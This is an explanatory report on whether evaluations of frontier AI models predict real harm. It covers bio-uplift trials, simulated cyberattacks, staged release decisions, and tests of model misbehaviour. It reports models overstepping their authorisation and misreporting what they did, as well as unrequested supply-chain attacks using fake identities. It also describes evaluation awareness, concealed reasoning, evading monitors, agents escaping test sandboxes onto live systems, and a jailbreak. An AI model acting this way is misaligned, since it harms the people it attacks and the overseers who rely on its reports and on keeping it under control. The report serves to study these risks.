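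Parry and colleagues also asked how a more worrying trial result would change the estimated risk. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the yearly risk would roughly double, to 0.7%. In the earlier study, a set of abilities that included a written virology test had multiplied the experts' estimate by five. The two figures are not directly comparable because the respondents and conditions were different. Still, if laboratory work is closer to the harm than written questions are, we might have expected the laboratory result to have the larger effect.

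*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a larger increase, using a model based on past cases and expert estimates. In its scenario, an AI system lets an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates to 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the added probability), so the estimate of yearly deaths depends heavily on how deadly such an epidemic would be.

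The Active Site trial can't quite rule out an uplift of 10 percentage points. The internet group had a success rate of 6.6%, and the upper end of the interval for the trial's main measure is 2.62 times that, or about 17%, an increase of nearly 11 points. This calculation is rough because it treats the 6.6% as exact. The most likely effect is much smaller, and the trial's simplified tasks are easier than making a dangerous pathogen. But a government that considered a 10-point uplift unacceptable would need a larger trial to rule that out, even for the models of mid-2025.

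Forecasts of epidemics are much harder to check than forecasts of laboratory trials, which can be scored within months, as these were. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will hardly help to decide between 0.005% and 1%, because even if the risk is 1%, a year without one is 99% likely.

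## Simulated cyberattacks and vulnerability discovery as indicators

Researchers can test cyberattacks more realistically than biological attacks. A model can attack a computer network that exists only for the test, from the first scan to full control, without harming anyone. Real cyberattacks are also frequent, so researchers could in principle compare test results with real outcomes. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limited access to new models because of their cyber abilities. They relied on different evidence, and they treated two models very differently despite similar results on the same simulated attack.

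### Puzzles, unknown flaws and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to reach a hidden "flag". The Cybench puzzles that SaferAI put to its experts are of this kind. Testers can run them cheaply and repeat them often, but each tests a specific skill in isolation.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level puzzles. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

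The AI Security Institute also rates tasks by how long a human expert would take. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of task the best models could complete at this success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months.

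This measure has nearly reached its limit. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a fairly low token cap. A top score shows that a model is very good at the puzzles, but if two models both reach it, their scores can't show which is more dangerous.

Searching real software for "zero-days", flaws that its maker doesn't know about, is a more direct test, since any flaw the model finds also exists outside the test. But the number of zero-days found doesn't measure danger, because many flaws are of little use to an attacker and defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first. The number also depends on how much code the model searched and how many false reports people had to sort through.

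Google's tests of its Gemini 4 Carbon model measure some of these abilities separately. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.2% on finding flaws in real software, 54.8% on judging whether attackers could exploit flaws, and 71.0% on fixing them. The tests use different tasks, so we can't compare the scores directly, but a reader who saw only the 88.2% could easily overestimate how many working attacks the model could produce.

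A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can combine many skills in one attack. The institute's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on these ranges, also describes "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

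Two models that perform similarly on single puzzles can perform very differently on a range, because small differences in reliability compound over the 32 steps of an attack. If the steps are independent and the model gets one attempt at each, as in the protein-design example, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). That rises to 27% at 96% per step and 52% at 98%.

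### What the simulations leave out

The institute's ranges have no active defenders and lack much of the security software that companies use. A model is not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

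Press coverage sometimes missed this distinction. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported the finding as showing that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The institute had not tested the model on such networks, so the finding was not evidence that it would fail on them.

The chance of detection could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model completes 30% of its attacks on an undefended network. If defenders have a 5% chance of stopping it at each of the 32 steps, its success rate falls to about 6%. If they have a 10% chance per step, it falls to about 1%. Nobody can convert a range score into a success rate against real companies without figures like these, which vary from company to company.

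Even a 1% success rate may be worthwhile for criminals who can attack many companies cheaply. The institute allowed each run up to 100 million tokens. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) gives that model's introductory price as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a full run would cost no more than $1,000. But failed attacks can also alert defenders, who may warn other companies.

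Simulations can understate the danger too. Models did better with more tokens and were still improving at the institute's token limit, so a well-funded attacker might get further. The models also worked alone in the institute's tests, while real attackers can step in when a model gets stuck. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way to the industrial ones, so that failure provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

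The AI Security Institute is now adding defences to its cyber ranges, and it has also tried several models on a real defended system. In a two-week project, it used them to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The models found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can find weaknesses in a defended system when its owners direct the search. An outsider would have less help and would have to avoid detection.

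Some professional testers of AI systems are more sceptical of the existing measures. Slater, an executive at a company that sells continuous AI security testing, says in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered such benchmarks "useless". The company benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks, but the institute found the same ceiling in its own puzzles. Slater wants tests in realistic environments that also measure how much effort an attack takes.

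### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, and a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model was too powerful for general release. The company's evidence included the model's success at finding flaws that people had overlooked or that were hard to detect. The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar tools.

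Critics replied that cheaper or publicly available models could find the same flaws. If they were right, Mythos Preview added little risk, and Anthropic was withholding it from many defenders for little benefit. But "finding" a flaw can mean different things. A small model may recognise a flaw when shown the right few lines of code, yet miss it in a million lines or report it among hundreds of false alarms. To settle the question, researchers would have to give several models the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, then count each model's real flaws found and false reports.

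The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that governments wanted independent verification. The AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with models it had already tested. Its results gave some support to both sides. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of apprentice-level puzzles, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the 32-step range, it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

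The range result was the clearest independent evidence about Mythos Preview's abilities, and it is good evidence that the model was better than earlier models at long attacks on undefended networks. It doesn't answer the critics, because Anthropic had cited the model's ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software, which is a different task from completing a simulated attack.

In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the original version, and completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison. The original version's result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two equally good versions with nine successes between them would differ by three or more in over a third of such comparisons. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement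 more likely, since no model had completed that range before. A developer that tests only the first version of a model can therefore miss a large change in what the model can do.

### Similar scores, different access

The institute reported its first results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs and beat Mythos Preview on a range of hacking puzzles. The institute's May report says GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 runs, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was already generally available when the first results came out, as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that day.

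| Model | Complete runs of the 32-step attack | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Selected organisations |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | The general public |

If the range score had determined access, Anthropic and OpenAI would have allowed similar access to the first two models that completed the attack. Factors other than the score may have justified the difference. Mythos Preview may have been much better at finding unknown flaws, or OpenAI may have had safeguards that made a public release safer. A model that completes an attack when testers direct it to may refuse the same request from a customer.

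The release of GPT-5.5 also weakened the case for keeping Mythos Preview restricted, because an attacker targeting a weakly defended network no longer needed Mythos Preview if a public model could do the job about as well. Axios concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. A head start of a few weeks could still have been valuable if defenders used it to fix serious flaws. In October, nearly six months after the announcement, Infobae's *Google restringe el acceso a su nueva IA Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) still described Mythos Preview as limited to certain trusted organisations.

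### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model can reach the company's Critical level for cyber abilities in two ways. It can find flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Both definitions refer to well-protected systems, which the institute's ranges do not simulate.

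On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This was another use of the cannot-rule-out rule, but OpenAI applied it before release and to its own staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the evidence about Astra as preliminary. It also cites a separate reason for strengthening the company's safeguards, which is that other OpenAI models breached Hugging Face during a test.

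*Path to Astra* (2026) states that by 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Twenty-five days earlier, the company had been unable to rule out that Astra had the dangerous ability.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* describes some of OpenAI's evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws that became public between June and August 2026. This second test is more convincing than one built on old flaws because Astra's training data ended in April, before the flaws were public.

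The strongest evidence came from real software. During testing, Astra found two zero-days and used them in larger attacks. In tests led by human experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working exploit. These findings are much closer to the Critical definition than a puzzle score is. However, the definition requires success in many critical systems without human intervention, and a few cases in expert-led tests can't alone establish how often Astra would succeed or how much help it would need. OpenAI also based its conclusion on other evaluations.

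OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and other customers. The public version helps with defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a staggered release that began with participants in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders.

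OpenAI therefore gave the public some access to a model that it had placed at its highest level of cyber danger, while Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. Ordinary users lose much less when access is split than when the whole model is withheld. But splitting access works only if attackers can't get around the refusals, because one who does has a more capable tool than the public version's score suggests. Two months later OpenAI split access further with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a separate model for security researchers that it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits they set.

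### Why Google limited Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and offered it first to approved cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. They received a version without the usual cyber safeguards. Google said a model this capable needed a phased release and it was still adjusting the safeguards for everyone else. It also gave the US government early access.

Google emphasised what Argon could do for defenders. The security company Wiz, which is part of Google's cloud business, used it to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and Google said that earlier frontier models had missed it. This suggests that attackers could not have found the flaw as easily with existing models, which is relevant to marginal risk. But it is only one flaw, and Google did not name the software or say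 whether anyone had fixed it. On a test of fixing flaws, Argon scored 68% and only tied for first place.

Google's formal reason for caution is in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main finding about cyberattacks the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching Cyber Uplift Level 1, at which a model could significantly help people carry out high-impact attacks. Google used the same wording for biological risks and for the model's potential to evade human oversight, so cyber ability was only one of several reasons.

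"Cannot rule out approaching" is a much weaker statement than OpenAI's about Astra, because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it, and failing to rule that out is weaker still. Google's response was also temporary. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google opened the model to users worldwide after about two weeks. Two weeks may be long enough for testers to find weaknesses in the safeguards, but it is very little time for hospitals and other organisations to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

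Google DeepMind tries to connect ability with harm. In a report on an earlier model, it describes studying past high-impact attacks, asking experts what each step had cost, and estimating how far AI could reduce those costs. Suppose an attack costs $200,000, including $150,000 to find a flaw. A model that cuts the cost of finding the flaw by 90% saves $135,000, reducing the total to $65,000, while the same percentage cut to a $5,000 step saves only $4,500. Unlike a puzzle score, this calculation shows which abilities would matter most to an attacker.

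Google DeepMind (2025) says that its tests cover every phase of an attack and draw on real-world data. This is a sound way to choose tests, but it does not validate the threshold. The costs are still expert estimates, and to validate the threshold Google would also need to know how many more attacks people would carry out if attacks became cheaper. Mowshowitz found the Argon report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also noted that Argon was much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise when it was being tested, though he found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

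### Evidence from real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a real espionage campaign in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. The attackers got the model to cooperate partly by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

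Unlike the ranges, this case involved real organisations with real defences, and attackers who had something to lose if they were detected. It also shows that a model can be useful to attackers without completing an attack alone. No model before Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range, so a rule that restricted only models able to complete it would not have restricted the model used in this campaign, which would have been a false negative. The human operators could make decisions that the model could not. They also had to check its work, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

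The campaign is weaker evidence of how much AI helped the attackers. The 80 to 90% figure is AI's share of the work, and it doesn't measure how much harder the campaign would have been without AI. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with ordinary tools and more staff. The account also relies mainly on Anthropic's own records, and a developer can report only the campaigns it detects.

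The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, says that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents in cyber operations from beginning to end. There is now little doubt that capable attackers want these tools. But these cases don't show that models with higher test scores cause more attacks, and nobody appears to have published a comparison that does.

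To make that comparison, researchers would need to allow for how many people use each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a popular model has 100 million users and is used in 50 attacks, while a specialised model has one million users and is used in five. The popular model is used in ten times as many attacks, but the specialised model's rate per user is ten times as high. Mythos Preview could have a very high score yet be used in almost no attacks simply because so few people have access to it. Attackers also choose models for their price and weak safeguards, not just their ability.

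The public release of GPT-5.5 gave everyone access to a model that had matched a restricted one on the same range, so its effects could help show whether range scores predict harm. If they do, attacks on small, weakly defended networks should have become more common or more successful after the release, compared with attacks on well-defended ones. Researchers could look for this change in insurance claims and police reports. Because victims rarely know which model an attacker used, researchers would also need developers' records of misuse, but developers have no such records for models that people download and run themselves.

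## Misbehaviour in tests as a reason to withhold a model

The simulated attacks in the previous section measure how well a model attacks when testers tell it to. OpenAI had a different reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

### Ability and tendency

A model's *capability* is what it can do when people try to get it to do something. Its *propensity* is how often it behaves in a certain way without being asked to. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this later model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The result shows that the model can carry out such an attack, but not whether it would attack a network without being told to.

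A single success is enough to establish a capability, but a tendency is a frequency, and it depends on the situation. A model might delete files without permission in one task out of ten when its instructions are vague, and never when they are clear. Its overall rate is then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the rate of misbehaviour in one kind of situation and each w is that situation's share of all use. Testers can measure the r's for the situations they think of. They usually don't know the w's before release, and a different prompt or set of tools can change the r's.

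More of a tendency is also not always better or worse. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15), but a reckless model takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first. They therefore model success as

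P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task allows, a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The factor A makes the probability 1 midway between the limits, and it drops to about a half at either limit. If u is infinite, so that there is no such thing as too much, the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities.

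Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted models' behaviour on held-out tasks. This is encouraging, but the tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and the researchers had deliberately pushed the models in one direction or the other. They also criticise existing tests of tendencies for reducing behaviour to one number that depends on the mix of situations tested, and for not separating what a model is inclined to do from what it can do. Both problems affect the results below.

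### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users.

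Press accounts of Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal give more detail. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes this as a regression, which OpenAI planned to investigate while continuing to refine the underlying model.

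These failings make each other worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model oversteps its authority in 10 of every 1,000 tasks. If it admits this nine times out of ten, one case stays hidden from users, but if it admits it half the time, five do. A model with access to someone's files can also do damage while trying to help, even if the user isn't malicious.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding laziness. Persistence fits the formula above well, because too little leaves the work unfinished and too much leads the model past its limits. The right amount also depends on the task. A user may want a model to keep trying fixes for a broken program but not ways into a locked account.

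OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders judge the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported the decision and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Engineers can estimate how often a brake failure causes a crash, so the comparison is stronger as an argument about duty than as one about risk.

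Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, also welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not remove the problem's cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and argued for government-led regulation.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

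On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision to withhold a model, the AI Security Institute published a finding about GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI rates Critical for cyber ability and had already released. The institute's figures are not about the withheld model, although some coverage presented the finding and the decision together.

The institute gave models a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a setting where internet access seemed to be available by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Some models responded with a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra also used fake identities to deceive developers.

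The tests took place in a simulation, where other language models generated the responses to the agents' actions and the agents could not reach any real system. The institute tested the model before its public release, with its cyber classifiers off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, so its result of zero is less certain.

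The 29.2% figure is the rate of completed attacks, so it depends on both tendency and ability. If two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but one succeeds in 73% of its attempts and the other in 16%, they will complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs despite being equally inclined to try. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the institute also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than the earlier models. But the ratio of 29.2 to 6.3 doesn't measure how much worse GPT-6 Astra's tendencies are.

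GPT-6 Astra often requested permission before acting, which neither earlier model did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning included the point that the reply was probably automatic. Going ahead was a failure, but a human supervisor might have refused permission, and the test didn't measure how the model would have responded to a refusal.

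The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) includes earlier results from the institute, in which the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly. A developer could accurately report either rate, or an overall rate that depends on how often users leave the scope unclear. If the two rates held for everyone who gives the model hard cybersecurity tasks, the overall rate would be about 1.6% with 10% of them leaving the scope unclear, and about 11% with 90% doing so.

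### Opposite rankings of the same models

OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. A test by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception and sabotage, suggests the same. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

| Test | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, supply-chain simulation | Completing an attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
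| OpenAI, warnings | Working around a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI, automatic reviewer | Trying to get around a refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI, very hard hacking puzzles | Attacking a decoy outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, office tasks | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Apollo Research, simulated research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
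| OpenAI, replayed coding work | Receiving a serious misbehaviour flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour rate ranges from 0.135% to 64%, depending on the test. Developers choose some test situations because they expect models to fail in them, so the high rates don't describe ordinary use. Adding a policy on when to ask for confirmation cut the model's rate on the office tasks from 18.8% to 8.0%. A rule that withheld any model with a misbehaviour rate above, say, 10% would have to specify the test and the prompt.

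A more serious problem is that the tests rank the two models differently. Someone choosing which model to restrict would pick GPT-6 Astra based on the institute's simulation, but GPT-5.6 Sol based on the other six tests. All the results could be correct. The hacking puzzles and the institute's simulation both involve hard cybersecurity tasks, but OpenAI offered its models a decoy inside the testing equipment, while the institute offered what looked like the wider internet. OpenAI says that the 0% on the decoy test doesn't establish that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

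The replayed coding work is the best guide to ordinary use, at least inside OpenAI. The company took 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, its programming tool, and had each model regenerate the last turn of each conversation while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious behaviour, defined as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra received 34 such flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one case, GPT-6 Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

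This test comes close to supplying the missing w's because its situations come from real work, although OpenAI cautions that customers use its models differently from its staff. The monitor could also have missed cases, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. If the monitor had caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases but only 37% of GPT-6 Astra's, the two models' true rates of serious misbehaviour would be about equal. A drop that large would be surprising, since OpenAI expects many severe actions to be obvious without the reasoning, but a smaller drop could explain some of the improvement.

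The critical essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better aligned may be a warning sign, because a model that had learned to hide misbehaviour would also score well. OpenAI's results don't show that this happened, but they do show that GPT-6 Astra can evade some monitors when instructed to.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, for example because a company's website is too simple or a puzzle resembles a known benchmark. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. The test understates the danger if the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, and overstates it if the model concludes that nothing is real and behaves carelessly.

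We can write the measured rate as

measured rate = a × r(aware) + (1 − a) × r(unaware)

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. The rate that matters for release is closer to r(unaware), though a model can also mistake real use for a test.

Apollo Research found that, at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra did so in 50.6%. If it behaved perfectly in that half of the runs, its misbehaviour rate in the other half would be about twice the measured rate, so the 0.17% in Apollo's test would become about 0.34%, which is still low. But models don't always write down what they notice. If GPT-6 Astra had silently recognised 95% of the tests, its misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs could be 20 times the measured rate, or 3.4%. Apollo, which had only three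 days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

In its replayed coding work, OpenAI tried to correct for the models' awareness of being tested. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of it in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that stated awareness does not explain the difference between the models, but the method can't remove unstated awareness.

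The AI Security Institute's simulation could instead have overstated the risk. GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that its targets were fake, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real systems. The institute called simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. It still thought the model might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation, partly because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

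### When models under test reached real systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration mistake left a testing environment connected to the internet. On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

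The AI Security Institute also had an incident, and its account, unlike most of the others, gives the number of runs. It ran cybersecurity tests 122 times with several models. In 10 runs (8%), agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, says that the attempts failed, that no harm is known to have resulted, and that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

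The instructions may have contributed. The institute had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools but, according to OpenAI, had not told them explicitly what uses were allowed. This fits the simulation, in which stating the scope more clearly reduced misbehaviour about thirtyfold.

In these incidents, real organisations lost control of access to their systems, which answers the objection that models only overstep in artificial tests where nothing is at stake. But the incidents don't validate the tests. The institute built its supply-chain simulation from cases that had already happened, so the simulation can't be credited with predicting them. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 also don't give a rate for that model without the number of runs it took part in, and several of them may have come from the same run.

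The tests may also measure too broad a category of behaviour. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the institute examined cheated at least sometimes on its cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of them. The institute defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal, which could include anything from a forbidden shortcut inside the test to an attack on a stranger's computer. The real incidents vary almost as widely. CBS News describes OpenAI models reading publicly available information on two US government websites, which is much less serious than the breach of Hugging Face.

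OpenAI could now make a better comparison by monitoring similar work by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It says it is extending its monitoring to customers' use of Astra. Judging by its replayed tasks, serious flags should be roughly half as common with Astra as with Sol. If monitoring finds the same difference, that would be some evidence that replaying tasks predicts how often a model is flagged in use. Linking flags to damage would take a further study.

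### The staff who doubt that some models can be released

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

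According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, one technical reason the sources gave is that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to exploit the reward and get around safeguards. Another is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that some models had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had at times been unable to control the systems. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* quotes a researcher who expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.

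The report's two dozen sources are good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, and they have presumably seen results that outsiders haven't. But accounts of the report give no failure rates, test conditions or model names, and we can't tell from two dozen people what share of the staff agrees. Today's test results also can't settle whether some models can *never* be released, because that depends on future safety research. The concern about concealed reasoning has the most support outside the report, because OpenAI published measurements of a similar change in GPT-6 Astra.

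OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so harmed its own interests, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The breaches by models under test support this, because withholding the models from the public would not have prevented them. Preventing such breaches requires restricting the developer's own use of its models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes some of these restrictions, including stricter isolation and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

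## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. The indicator was a weakness in a model's protections. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was voluntary, and no customers depended on that model yet.

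### From launch to shutdown

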